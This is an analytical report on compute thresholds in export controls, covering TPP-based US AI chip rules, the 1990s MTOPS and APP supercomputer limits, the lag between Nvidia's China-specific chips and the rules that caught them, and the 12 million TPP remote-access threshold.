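The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) uses bandwidth in this way, but only to decide how officials treat licence applications. A chip can get case-by-case review for export to China if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second (DRAM is the type of memory used in HBM). Nvidia's H200 is well below both limits. According to the hardware vendor Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, AMD's MI325X performs 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. This gives it a TPP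 of 20,800, which is 1% below the limit.

A chip with 5,200 trillion 4-bit operations per second would also have a TPP of 20,800, but could run 4-bit models much faster than the MI325X. The rule avoids that problem for now by accepting only chips that were already on sale in the United States when it came out. It handles SRAM-based chips like the Groq 3 LPU less well, because their very high memory bandwidth doesn't count as DRAM bandwidth.

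### Is TPP good enough?

Aarne and Petrie think technical thresholds will always be imperfect but are still workable. They point out that the October 2023 version of 3A090 seems to have covered the relevant chips, since buyers turned from legal workarounds to smuggling. They are partly right, because the smuggling suggests that the rule kept the most valuable chips out of legal trade. But when they were writing in April 2025, Chinese companies had more than 1.3 million H20s on order, according to IFP. The 2023 definition was fairly successful for training but left a large coverage gap for inference.

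Another advantage of TPP is that a company can calculate it from a datasheet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes a commenter's complaint that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rules. The bureau disagreed but simplified the calculations for 3A090 anyway. Adding a correction for every number format and type of memory would make the calculations complex again and give designers more limits to build around.

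Even TPP is too complicated for some companies that have to apply the rules. CSET notes that chip factories cannot screen customers' design files for TPP or density, and mostly rely on what customers tell them. The Federal Register rule therefore lets factories use a cruder measure, the transistor count, in some cases. If they package a chip outside China and it has fewer than 30 billion transistors, they need not presume that it belongs in the upper tier. A factory can estimate the count from the die area and the manufacturing process. The count doesn't change when a developer switches from 8 bits to 4, though it includes transistors used for cache.

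TPP's errors matter more for some uses than for others. TPP works well as a minimum for leading chips, because Rubin's TPP is at least 13 times the threshold of 4,800 in every format. It works less well near the threshold, where designers have the most reason to exploit its weaknesses. It works worst as a ceiling or a running total, because a different choice of format can change the result by 40% or more. A treaty that capped each country's total computing power would need such a running total.

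States could avoid some of this by declaring chip specifications instead of a single score. The January 2026 rule already requires applicants to report TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, the speed of links between chips and peak power use. If states also declared each chip's speed in each number format, inspectors could recalculate the totals under a new formula without asking every owner to declare the same chips again.

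## What happened to the supercomputer export thresholds of the 1990s and 2000s?

Between 1992 and 2002 the US government raised its export limit for computers almost a thousandfold, and ordinary machines kept catching up with it. In 2006 officials also replaced the unit of measurement, more than ten years after a government-commissioned study found that the old unit was a poor basis for export controls.

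### The limits in MTOPS

From August 1991 to April 2006, US officials rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). CTP estimated the most operations a computer could complete in a second. A 64-bit operation counted as one operation, and a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds of one.

Adding processors to a computer raised its score almost in proportion. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), gives chipmakers' performance estimates. One 550 MHz Pentium III Xeon, an Intel server chip, was estimated at 1,283 MTOPS, and eight in one computer at 8,983. Each additional chip therefore added, on average, about 86% of the first chip's score.

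The limit depended on the destination. From January 1996, US rules sorted countries into four tiers, and the third included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The table gives the licence limit for civilian buyers in third-tier countries, and a general limit for the years before the tiers existed. Most of the dates come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), and most of the machines come from GAO's reports.

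| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | How long it lasted | Ordinary computer with a similar score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | 195 | About 2 years | A PC of about 1996 (extrapolated) |
| 1994 | 1,500 | About 2 years | A PC with one 733 MHz Pentium III, 1999 (1,710) |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 42 months | A server with eight 550 MHz Xeons, 1999 (8,983) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6 months | A server with eight 750 MHz Xeons, expected in mid-2000 (12,251) |
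| February 2000 | 20,000 | 7 months | A four-processor server, expected in autumn 2000 (24,000) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 4 months | An eight-processor server, expected in early 2001 (26,000) |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 12 months | A server with about 15 Intel Itanium chips (calculated) |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 52 months, until the unit changed | A server with 32 Itanium chips, 2002 (about 190,000) |

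The government raised the limit seven times in all. The increases came about 16 months apart on average from 1994 to January 2002, and seven months apart from July 1999. Over the decade, the limit roughly doubled every year ((190,000 ÷ 195)^(1/10) ≈ 1.99).

Faster chips explain only part of the late surge. The July 1999 limit allowed for eight Xeons at 1,750 MTOPS each, and the January 2002 limit allowed for 32 Itaniums at about 6,500 each. The chips had become nearly four times as fast, and officials had also begun to treat 32-chip servers as ordinary products. Together these changes account for the fifteenfold increase.

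### Six months' notice to Congress

Officials based the later limits on products that the industry expected to sell within about six months. In August 2000, they expected an eight-processor computer with a score of 26,000 to be widely available early the next year, so they set the limit at 28,000. That left a margin of 8%. Computers that double in speed every year improve by that much in less than six weeks.

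In November 1997, after American computers had reached weapons laboratories in Russia and China, Congress required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Four departments then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. The President could raise the notification level, but the new level took effect only 180 days after a report to Congress justifying it.

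The President could still raise the licence limit for civilian buyers immediately, so the two limits diverged. In February 2000 President Clinton asked to raise the notification level to 12,500 MTOPS, and the increase took effect on 14 August. Sixteen days later he told Congress that 12,500 was too low and asked for 28,000, which took effect in February 2001. In the meantime, a computer of 20,000 MTOPS needed no licence, but its exporter still had to notify the government and wait. Congress shortened its notice period to 60 days in October 2000, and the increase that President Bush announced on 2 January 2002 took effect on 5 March.

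International agreement took longer. The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, and its limit was still 28,000 MTOPS when the United States raised its own to 190,000. American companies could use an exemption to sell computers that foreign competitors needed a licence to export. State Department officials told GAO that if the United States acted alone, later agreements might be harder to reach. The group agreed to 190,000 in December 2002, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records that the figure entered the US list a year later.

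The 1997 law also named MTOPS as the unit. In December 2001 the European Union proposed that the Wassenaar Arrangement drop its MTOPS limit. The United States refused, partly because its own law required the unit. When a law specifies a unit, the government may have to defend it abroad even after its own experts have given up on it.

### What GAO criticised

The 1997 law required each report to Congress to address whether other countries could supply computers at the new level, what military uses such computers had, and how those uses would affect US security. GAO found the reports inadequate each time it reviewed them.

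In 1999 GAO objected that the government justified higher limits by calling computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable" without defining either term. The next year, GAO found that the President's August report mentioned only 22 of the 172 military applications known to run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS (*Export Controls*, 2000).

The clearest failure was the increase in the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS. The administration told Congress that ten companies would be selling 32-processor Itanium servers by early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that the auditors contacted all ten and found only one, Unisys, making such a server. Commerce officials had relied on what the industry told them and had not formally studied foreign supply. Licensing was also blocking few sales. In 2001 the department received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved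 all but one.

The State Department accepted that the analysis had gaps but rejected GAO's conclusion. It argued that governments could no longer control this much computing power, because buyers could link smaller computers together. Commerce pointed out that GAO itself had called the controls on individual machines ineffective for this reason in 2000. GAO replied that linked computers were slower and harder to run, and that a higher limit would let foreign weapons programmes avoid those problems.

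GAO was right about the procedure, since a forecast that fails for nine companies out of ten is a poor basis for more than doubling a limit. State had the better argument about the direction of the technology. A more careful report might have delayed the increase by a year or two, but ordinary servers would still have gotten faster.

### When a threshold can work

The most useful analysis of the problem came early. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, set out a way to test whether any threshold could still be useful. Their method rests on three premises, which Goodman and Wolcott applied again with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998):

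- Some problems important to national security need very powerful computers.
- Some countries of concern have the scientists and the military programmes to make use of such computers.
- Such computers have features that let governments control them.

The third premise gives a lower bound for a useful threshold, which is the performance that a determined buyer can get whatever the rules are. A threshold below this bound burdens trade and stops nobody. Computers become hard to control when they are small, cheap and numerous, when resellers handle them, and when owners can add processors without the maker's help. The first premise gives an upper bound, which is the least performance that the dangerous applications need. A threshold above this bound lets through machines that are good enough for those applications. If the lower bound rises past the upper one, no useful threshold exists.

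In 1995 there was already only a narrow gap between the computing power that could no longer be controlled and the power that important applications needed. According to GAO in 1998, the Stanford study judged computers of about 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS already uncontrollable and forecast that this level would rise to 7,000 by 1997. It found important applications at about 7,000 and from 10,000 upwards. The government set the export threshold for civilian buyers at 7,000. By October 1999 an eight-processor server reached almost 9,000 MTOPS, and chipmakers expected such servers to exceed 12,000 by mid-2000. On these figures, the gap closed in less than five years.

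The rising thresholds didn't pass the needs of every military application at once. The 1998 study found that shallow-water modelling for submarine design ran on computers of 8,000 to 9,000 MTOPS, while simulating the effect of blasts on underground structures took 20,000 to 22,000. By 2002, computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs. Officials who prepared that year's increase told GAO that they had based the figure on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on military uses.

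The upper bound is the weaker part of the method. Engineers tend to use the fastest computer they can afford, so an application may run on a much more powerful machine than it needs. A slower computer can often do the same job in more time, and the designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules. Still, a 2001 Energy Department study concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers, and by then the export limit was 85,000 MTOPS.

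The study also said little about who could use the computers. Its principal author told GAO that nobody had assessed in 1995 what military advantage particular countries would gain. That assessment concerns the second premise, and later government reports did not provide it.

### Linked processors

CTP rated single machines, but by the late 1990s a buyer could use a cluster instead, which is a group of ordinary computers that work on parts of the same problem over a network. In May 1999 a committee advising the Commerce Department reported that cluster builders had reached about 70,000 MTOPS with readily available parts. The licence limit that July was 12,300 MTOPS. One of the clusters in GAO's report was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country.

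Clusters were cheap to build. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, estimated that linking the computers added only 10% to 30% to their cost, and that clusters performed up to a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. Running them was harder because, without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. Some problems also can't be divided into parts that separate computers can solve at the same time.

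The CTP limit therefore missed clusters whose parts were each below it. Adding up the parts' scores would also have been a poor measure, because it ignores the time that processors spend waiting for one another. The scores of 41 Pentium IIIs from 1999 add up to 70,000 MTOPS, but the chips' usefulness as a cluster depends heavily on the network between them.

CTP also ranked single machines badly, because it depended mostly on a chip's clock speed and did not measure how fast the chip could fetch data from memory. TPP has the same weakness. In 1997 a group of officials, academics and industry specialists found that computers with equal CTP could differ twofold in actual performance. The group considered CTP still usable for single processors but advised officials to review any such measure every two years.

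### Adjusted peak performance

In 2005 the United States and Japan proposed a new unit, adjusted peak performance (APP), and the Wassenaar Arrangement accepted it unanimously. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains the calculation:

APP = the sum, over all processors, of (weight × trillions of 64-bit additions and multiplications per second)

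The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors have a higher weight because they reached more of their theoretical speed on the applications that concerned officials. CTP had overrated machines built from ordinary processors relative to vector supercomputers, and the new weights corrected this.

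The guide's examples show that a cluster's APP depends on how its processors are connected. A 2.6 GHz AMD Opteron processor does two operations per cycle, or 0.0052 trillion per second, which gives it an APP of 0.00156 WT. A server with four of them has an APP of 0.00624 WT. Linking 256 of those servers by Ethernet, an ordinary office network, leaves the APP at 0.00624 WT because only the fastest server counts. Cray's XT3 supercomputer, with 1,024 of the same processors on Cray's own network, has an APP of 1.6 WT.

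Officials had therefore stopped trying to cover clusters on standard networks, although these could do much of the same work. This deliberate gap made the list much easier to keep current. The first APP limit was 0.75 WT, 120 times the score of the four-processor server, while the limit of August 2000 had been only 8% above the server it was meant to clear. If ordinary servers doubled in speed every year, a 120-fold margin would last almost seven years.

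Governments have still had to raise the limit, though less often than in 2000. The Wassenaar Arrangement agreed increases at its plenaries of December 2009, 2011, 2013 and 2015. The United States was slow to adopt the first of these. A notice that a trade compliance firm reproduces in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* dates the President's report to Congress to 7 February 2011, 14 months after the agreement. Later increases moved faster, as the Federal Register shows:

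| Agreed | US rule published | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2011 | July 2012 | 7 months |
| December 2015 | September 2016 | 9 months |

The second of these rules, in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016), still followed a presidential report to Congress, so the 1997 procedure remained in use after the unit Congress wrote it for had been dropped. The limit later reached 29 WT, and the current Wassenaar figure appears to be 70 WT. A separate entry covers software for developing or producing computers above a set limit, which is 24 WT in the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's list as amended in 2025. The changes named in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) include lasers, cameras and parachutes but not computers.

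APP would be a poor unit for AI hardware. Any processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic scores zero, however fast it is at 8 or 4 bits. The guide also counts InfiniBand, now common in AI data centres, as a standard network, and the scores of computers connected by a standard network need not be added together. A data centre with thousands of accelerators could therefore score no more than one of its servers.

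### What carries over to AI hardware

When the thresholds went out of date, they mostly covered too many computers, which did fairly little harm. From November 1997 to August 1999, the US government approved 4,092 exports of powerful computers to tier 3 countries. Only 141 of them needed a licence, and the rest went ahead after the exporter notified the government. Manufacturers lost time and perhaps some sales, but countries outside tiers 1 and 2 took only about 6% of US exports of such computers.

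Officials in the 1990s raised the limits because they thought they could no longer enforce the old ones, even though the newly freed computers had military uses. Raising the limit on an AI list to fix over-coverage could be a mistake. If an AI danger needs only a fixed amount of computing, a higher limit would create a coverage gap by freeing hardware that still poses that danger.

AI hardware is easier to control than older computers in one respect, because most accelerators go to a limited number of large data centres. The old limits failed because office PCs and small servers reached them. In Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's method, the lower bound depends on what anyone can buy, so for AI it is probably closer to a gaming chip than to the newest accelerator. That leaves more room to set a threshold than officials had in 1999.

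The upper bound is less favourable for AI, because developers keep finding ways to reach a given ability with less computing, whereas a given submarine or blast simulation needed roughly the same amount from one year to the next. For a danger that depends on a fixed level of ability, the upper bound falls while gaming chips push the lower bound up, so the range in which a threshold can be set shrinks. The upper bound rises for a danger that arises only at the frontier, because training runs there keep growing. A treaty aimed at both dangers would need a threshold low enough for the first, and could not safely raise it just because frontier training runs had grown.

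## How far have US AI chip rules lagged behind the chips since 2022?

The US government took 8 to 12 months to restrict each chip Nvidia designed for China, and about four years to restrict the memory that AI chips use. Technical drafting accounts for part of the earliest delay, but most of the later delays came from trade and policy decisions. The government also twice eased controls on chips it had already restricted.

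### The record in months

The A800, H800 and H20 are Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market. Their shipping dates are approximate because Nvidia announced the chips without publishing delivery figures.

| Rule in force | Product outside it | First volume shipments | First measure to restrict it | Lag (months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None for AI chips | A100 | May 2020 | Entry of October 2022 | 29 |
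| October 2022 entry | A800 | About November 2022 | Revised entry, 17 November 2023 | 12 |
| October 2022 entry | H800 | About March 2023 | Revised entry, 17 November 2023 | 8 |
| Revised entry | H20 | About April 2024 | Letter to Nvidia, 9 April 2025 | 12 |
| Both entries | HBM2e sold as separate stacks | Late 2020 | HBM entry, December 2024 | About 49 |

The table omits the H100 and H200 because the thresholds already covered them when they first shipped. Every product that escaped the controls after 2022 was either a chip designed to stay under a published limit or a component the entry did not mention.

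In 2023, the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* cited press reports that officials expected to update the rules at least once a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has issued chip rules every year since, but it has not changed the main thresholds for total processing performance (TPP) and performance density since November 2023.

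### The A800 and H800

In August 2022, before any public rule existed, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China. According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, the requirement also applied to any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in both computing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips, so a chip that fell short on either would be exempt.

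The October 2022 entry used the same two-part test, covering a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. A month later, Nvidia announced the A800, which matched the A100's computing speed but fell outside the entry because its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The H800, which followed in March 2023, likewise combined the H100's computing speed with slower links.

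The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took about a year to close the gap in its 2022 chip rule, and spent some of that time on technical work. It received 43 comments covering 78 topics. One commenter pointed out that the 2022 entry counted "operations" without defining them. BIS agreed, and worked with an industry advisory committee on a formula for total processing performance (TPP) to replace the old measure. It also dropped the data exchange threshold, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. In one reply to commenters, BIS still says it kept that threshold, although the revised entry has none, so the drafters were probably changing the entry until late in the process.

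The bureau gave companies 30 days' notice for most of the new rule. It rejected longer notice because a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. But on 23 October 2023, according to Nvidia, the government told the company that the restrictions on its most powerful data-centre chips applied immediately.

Nvidia has not published sales of the A800 or H800. The best public figure for the A800 comes from the Financial Times, which reported in August 2023 that four large Chinese companies had ordered about 100,000 for delivery that year. They had also ordered $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024, and the October 2023 rule would have blocked most of those if they were A800s or H800s. An earlier rule would also have blocked some of the 2023 deliveries, while a later one would have let much of the 2024 order through.

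Closing the gap did not recover chips that had already shipped. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. By then, the US had controlled exports of the H800 for more than a year.

### A worked example: the H20

The H20 is the best case for separating the parts of the lag, because the dates are well known.

1. BIS published its revised thresholds on 17 October 2023. By mid-November, the trade press had the specifications of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fit just below them.
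2. On 2 December 2023 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chipmakers against designing around the limits. If a redesigned chip still enabled AI, Raimondo said, "I'm going to control it the very next day."
3. Distributors expected small batches of H20s in the first quarter of 2024 and larger quantities from the second.
4. In November 2024 Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, identified a leading Chinese language model whose developer, Tencent, had trained it on H20s.
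5. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China.

The lag was 12 months counting from April 2024, or about 14 counting from the first small batches of the chip. For nearly all of that time, the government had not decided to act. Officials knew about the chip before it shipped, and the final measure took hardly any time to draft because it was a letter to one company.

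Because the measure was a letter, entry 3A090 never changed, so strictly speaking the H20's revision lag is still running after about 32 months. According to Nvidia, the requirement also covers any other chip that matches the H20's memory bandwidth, its speed of data exchange, or a combination of the two. A revised entry might use similar conditions, but other designers cannot look them up in 3A090.

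The number of chips that got through can only be estimated roughly. SemiAnalysis forecast in mid-2024 that Nvidia would deliver more than a million H20s within months, at $12,000 to $13,000 each. Nvidia then reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in April 2025. At $12,500 each, that is about 370,000 more chips, for a total of about 1.4 million.

How much computing this represents depends on the measure:

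- By TPP, 1.4 million H20s equal about 210,000 H100s (1.4 million × 2,370 ÷ 15,800).
- By memory bandwidth, they equal about 1.7 million H100s (1.4 million × 4 ÷ 3.35).

The second figure is eight times the first, so officials who judged the leak by TPP would have thought it modest. This may be one reason the government took so long to decide.

The licence requirement blocked sales for only about three months. On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant licences. Howard Lutnick, then Commerce Secretary, linked the decision to a deal over Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets, and in August officials said they expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue. Few sales followed, because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia reported about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025.

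### Memory and stockpiling

The chip rules of 2022 and 2023 restricted finished accelerators but not high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a Chinese chipmaker could buy the memory for its own accelerators abroad. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* added an HBM entry in December 2024. The rule took effect on 2 December, but companies had until the end of the month to comply with some of the controls, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*.

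The 49-month lag in the table somewhat overstates the failure. Before October 2022, Chinese companies could buy whole A100s, so officials had little reason to restrict the memory alone. The lag was 26 months when counted from the first chip rule.

In August 2024, four months before BIS restricted HBM exports, Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's HBM in anticipation of US restrictions. SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei had been able to stockpile 13 million stacks. Each Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so that is enough memory for about 1.6 million 910Cs, which would have the same total TPP as 1.3 million H100s.

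| Gap | Estimated quantity | H100s with the same total TPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A800, orders for 2023 | 100,000 chips | 32,000 |
| H20, to April 2025 | 1.4 million chips | 210,000 |
| HBM, Huawei's stockpile | 13 million stacks | 1.3 million, if Huawei can make or buy enough processors |

These estimates come from different sources and cover different periods, so only their rough sizes can be compared. Even so, the stockpile of memory, which was not yet listed, may have mattered more than all the chips that Nvidia designed around the thresholds. The condition in the last row is important because memory is useless without processors. But Huawei could keep using the stockpile for as long as it kept obtaining processors, so the effects of the late memory rule could last for years.

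Gupta and colleagues describe the same behaviour with chips. Chinese companies bought more A100s once they realised they would lose access, and have stockpiled again whenever they expected new restrictions. A lag therefore probably does the most harm in its last few months, between the first credible rumour and the effective date.

### Slow drafting and deliberate policy

The H200 shows how quickly the US government can write a chip rule once it knows what it wants. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, as The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) records. The rule took effect on 15 January 2026, 38 days later. This was an easier job than the 2023 revision because it changed how officials treat applications and needed no new formula. Other rules in the same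 period took far longer:

| Starting point | Rule in effect | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BIS acknowledges the gap in remote access, October 2023 | 19 November 2026 | 37 months |
| BIS announces that it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, May 2025 | 19 November 2026 | 18 months |
| President Trump announces H200 sales, December 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 38 days |

The H200 had been in the upper tier since its first shipments in 2024, so it never fell into a coverage gap. For more than a year, officials normally refused licences to sell it to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips under its new limits on TPP and memory bandwidth. Total shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers, and exporters must show that the sales will not delay American orders.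 An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment.

Factories in Asia make most of these chips, and bringing them into the United States for the laboratory test presumably exposes them to a 25% tariff that took effect on the same day as the rule. The Computer & Internet Lawyer describes the announcement as an easing of the earlier policy. The H200 was still a powerful chip when the government decided to allow its sale, and nothing about the timing suggests that the old entry had simply gone out of date.

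In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on companies on its blacklist, the Entity List, to firms that they own. Six weeks later, also as part of trade bargaining, it suspended this Affiliates Rule for a year in exchange for China suspending export controls on rare earths, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) found that BIS added 143 names to the Entity List in 2025 but neither added nor removed any in the first half of 2026. Such a sudden halt looks more like policy than a shortage of staff.

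The AI Diffusion Rule involved a different kind of delay, in which the text stayed in the regulations after the policy had changed. The Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025, and it would have required a licence to export upper-tier chips to any country, as Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left the text in the regulations until November 2026. BIS had planned to remove it by the end of September. For 18 months, exporters had to work out which parts still applied, and Morrison Foerster notes that some of those parts had put earlier official guidance into law.

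The longest delay concerned remote access to chips that were already on the list, so changing the thresholds would not have helped. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held in a 2009 opinion that renting out computing power is not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent chips abroad that it could not import. By 2023, two blacklisted Chinese firms, iFlytek and SenseTime, were reportedly using A100s through a cloud company. That October, BIS wrote that it shared the concern about remote access and asked for comments on possible rules.

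BIS (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, rather than its own drafters, with writing and directing the rule that eventually dealt with remote access. That suggests the decision had been waiting for someone more senior. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale have another 90 days to obtain a licence, so for them the delay will have lasted about 40 months.

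Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls, "albeit in fits and starts". The list itself has tightened, with lower thresholds and an entry for high-bandwidth memory, but the trend is harder to see in licensing decisions since July 2025. The A800 and H800 are the best evidence in the US record of how fast an AI hardware list can keep up, because the government wanted to close that gap and still needed 8 to 12 months.

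### Gaming cards and other over-coverage

The Bureau of Industry and Security said it exempted chips not meant for data centres in 2023 so that the new limits would not cover more and more of them over time. But the exemption ends at a total processing performance of 4,800, and one gaming card was already above that.

The card was Nvidia's RTX 4090, with a TPP of about 5,300. BIS created a licence exception that let a seller export it to China after notifying the bureau and waiting 25 days, if no agency objected. Nvidia instead brought out a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with 11% fewer processing cores. By that ratio its TPP is about 4,700, which is 2% under the limit, so the United States gained very little security.

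Over-coverage of gaming cards has grown slowly since then. The next flagship, the RTX 5090 of January 2025, has a TPP of about 6,700, but the second-best card in that generation has only about 3,600. TPP rose about 11% a year between the two flagships and 7% a year between the second-best cards. At those rates, second-best cards would pass the 4,800 threshold between late 2027 and 2029. Data-centre chips have improved several times faster, so it should become easier to set a threshold that separates the two markets.

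Gaming cards are also probably not wholly harmless. Gupta and colleagues cite reports that Chinese data centres use them for AI. Nvidia's driver software prevents these cards from exchanging data directly, which slows down large training runs. The case for exempting gaming cards rested partly on this restriction, but outsiders broke it in less than two years. In 2024 a start-up called Tiny Corp released a modified driver that removed it from the 4090.

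The 2022 rule was worded too broadly. It applied to anything elsewhere on the US list that met the performance limits, so companies had to check products that had little to do with AI. One commenter estimated that it affected tens of millions of components and other items. BIS replied that it had never meant to cover routers or switches, and in 2023 it named nine entries for companies to check instead. To limit over-coverage, the November 2026 rule exempts systems by purpose, specifically those that online shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts.

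The US transistor-count limits that chip factories may use to show that a chip is harmless rise automatically in 2027 and 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, but the threshold of 4,800 has no scheduled increase.

### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

Under the remote-access rule of 19 November 2026, the computing that a data centre provides to Chinese companies is "significant" if it exceeds 12 million TPP. Dividing this threshold by one chip's TPP gives the equivalent number of chips, and dividing that number by 72 gives the number of Nvidia's standard large racks.

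| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed | Racks of 72 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 | Usually sold in servers of 8, so 95 servers |
| B200 | 40,000 | 300 | 4.2 |
| B300 | 60,000 | 200 | 2.8 |
| Rubin, at Nvidia's training speed | 140,000 | 86 | 1.2 |
| Rubin, at Nvidia's higher speed for running models | 200,000 | 60 | 0.8 |

A rack of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, is well below the limit, while two Rubin racks exceed it at either speed.

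DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. It used 2,048 chips with a combined TPP of 32 million, 2.7 times the new limit. With 760 H800s, roughly the number the limit allows, the same run would take about 3,700 hours, or five months. A Chinese company could therefore repeat one of the best-known Chinese training runs of 2024 by renting chips from a single data centre that would not need a licence. It could go faster by renting from several centres, provided they did not share work as a unified whole.

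As racks improve, customers will reach the limit of 12 million TPP by renting less hardware. In late 2024 it took more than four of the newest racks, and now it takes one or two. Meanwhile the largest training runs keep growing, so the limit will be a shrinking share of the computing power needed to train a frontier model. If the purpose is to keep Chinese developers away from the frontier, the limit will come to cover more rentals than it needs to. But the Bureau of Industry and Security describes a wider purpose, which includes running advanced models as well as training them, and a fixed amount of rented computing power will be able to run better models every year.

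According to its summary, the rule lets the Commerce Secretary add countries to the licence requirement after consulting other officials, but the summary describes no similar power to change the 12 million figure. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how linked sites are defined. The figure could therefore change in a later version, as the October 2022 limits did after a year.

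### Are hardware limits futile?

Gupta and colleagues argue that US policy rests on a false assumption, namely that restricting chips restricts what a country's developers can build. Their main evidence is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent released in November 2024 and that performed as well as leading open models of the time. Tencent's documentation states that it trained the model on H20s. The researchers went through the training code and found several techniques that get more out of weaker hardware:

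- The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that only part of it is active for each word.
- Training used 16-bit numbers for much of the work, which can be up to 2.5 times as fast as using 32-bit numbers throughout.
- The software split the model and its training data across many chips, so no single chip had to hold everything.

They conclude that better software can get around any limit on total processing performance (TPP). They think officials who restrict one chip after another are always responding to the last workaround.

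The only evidence that Tencent used the H20 is its own statement. The researchers tried to identify the hardware from the code alone. A communications library ruled out AMD's chips, the number format ruled out Nvidia's older ones, and a feature for direct data transfer ruled out gaming cards. Several data-centre chips remained possible, including the A100 and H100, and the code did not show which was used. Tencent had acknowledged using A100s for another model that year, and it would have had good reason not to disclose using restricted chips. However, the H20 was easy to buy, and there is no evidence that Tencent's statement is false.

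If Tencent did use H20s, the case is stronger evidence against the threshold than against hardware limits in general, because the H20 was legal. A list that covered it would have left Tencent with smuggled, rented or Chinese chips. All three were available, but the researchers themselves describe the supply of smuggled chips as limited.

Better software is also available to everyone, so a developer who uses a mixture of experts and 16-bit numbers on H100s will still be ahead of one who uses them on H20s. Shared improvements in efficiency therefore do little to undermine a policy that aims to preserve a lead.

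The reply to the futility argument is that delay and cost still matter. One commenter on the 2022 rule, who doubted that the controls would affect Chinese weapons, wrote that China could probably make the advanced chips it needed, but more slowly and at significant cost. Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model allows a rough estimate of the cost. Tencent reported 52 billion active parameters and 7 trillion training tokens, which implies about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If the chips ran at 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed, finishing the training run in 90 days would take about 4,700 H20s or 710 H100s. At rough prices of $12,500 per H20 and $27,500 per H100, the H20s would cost $59 million and the H100s $20 million.

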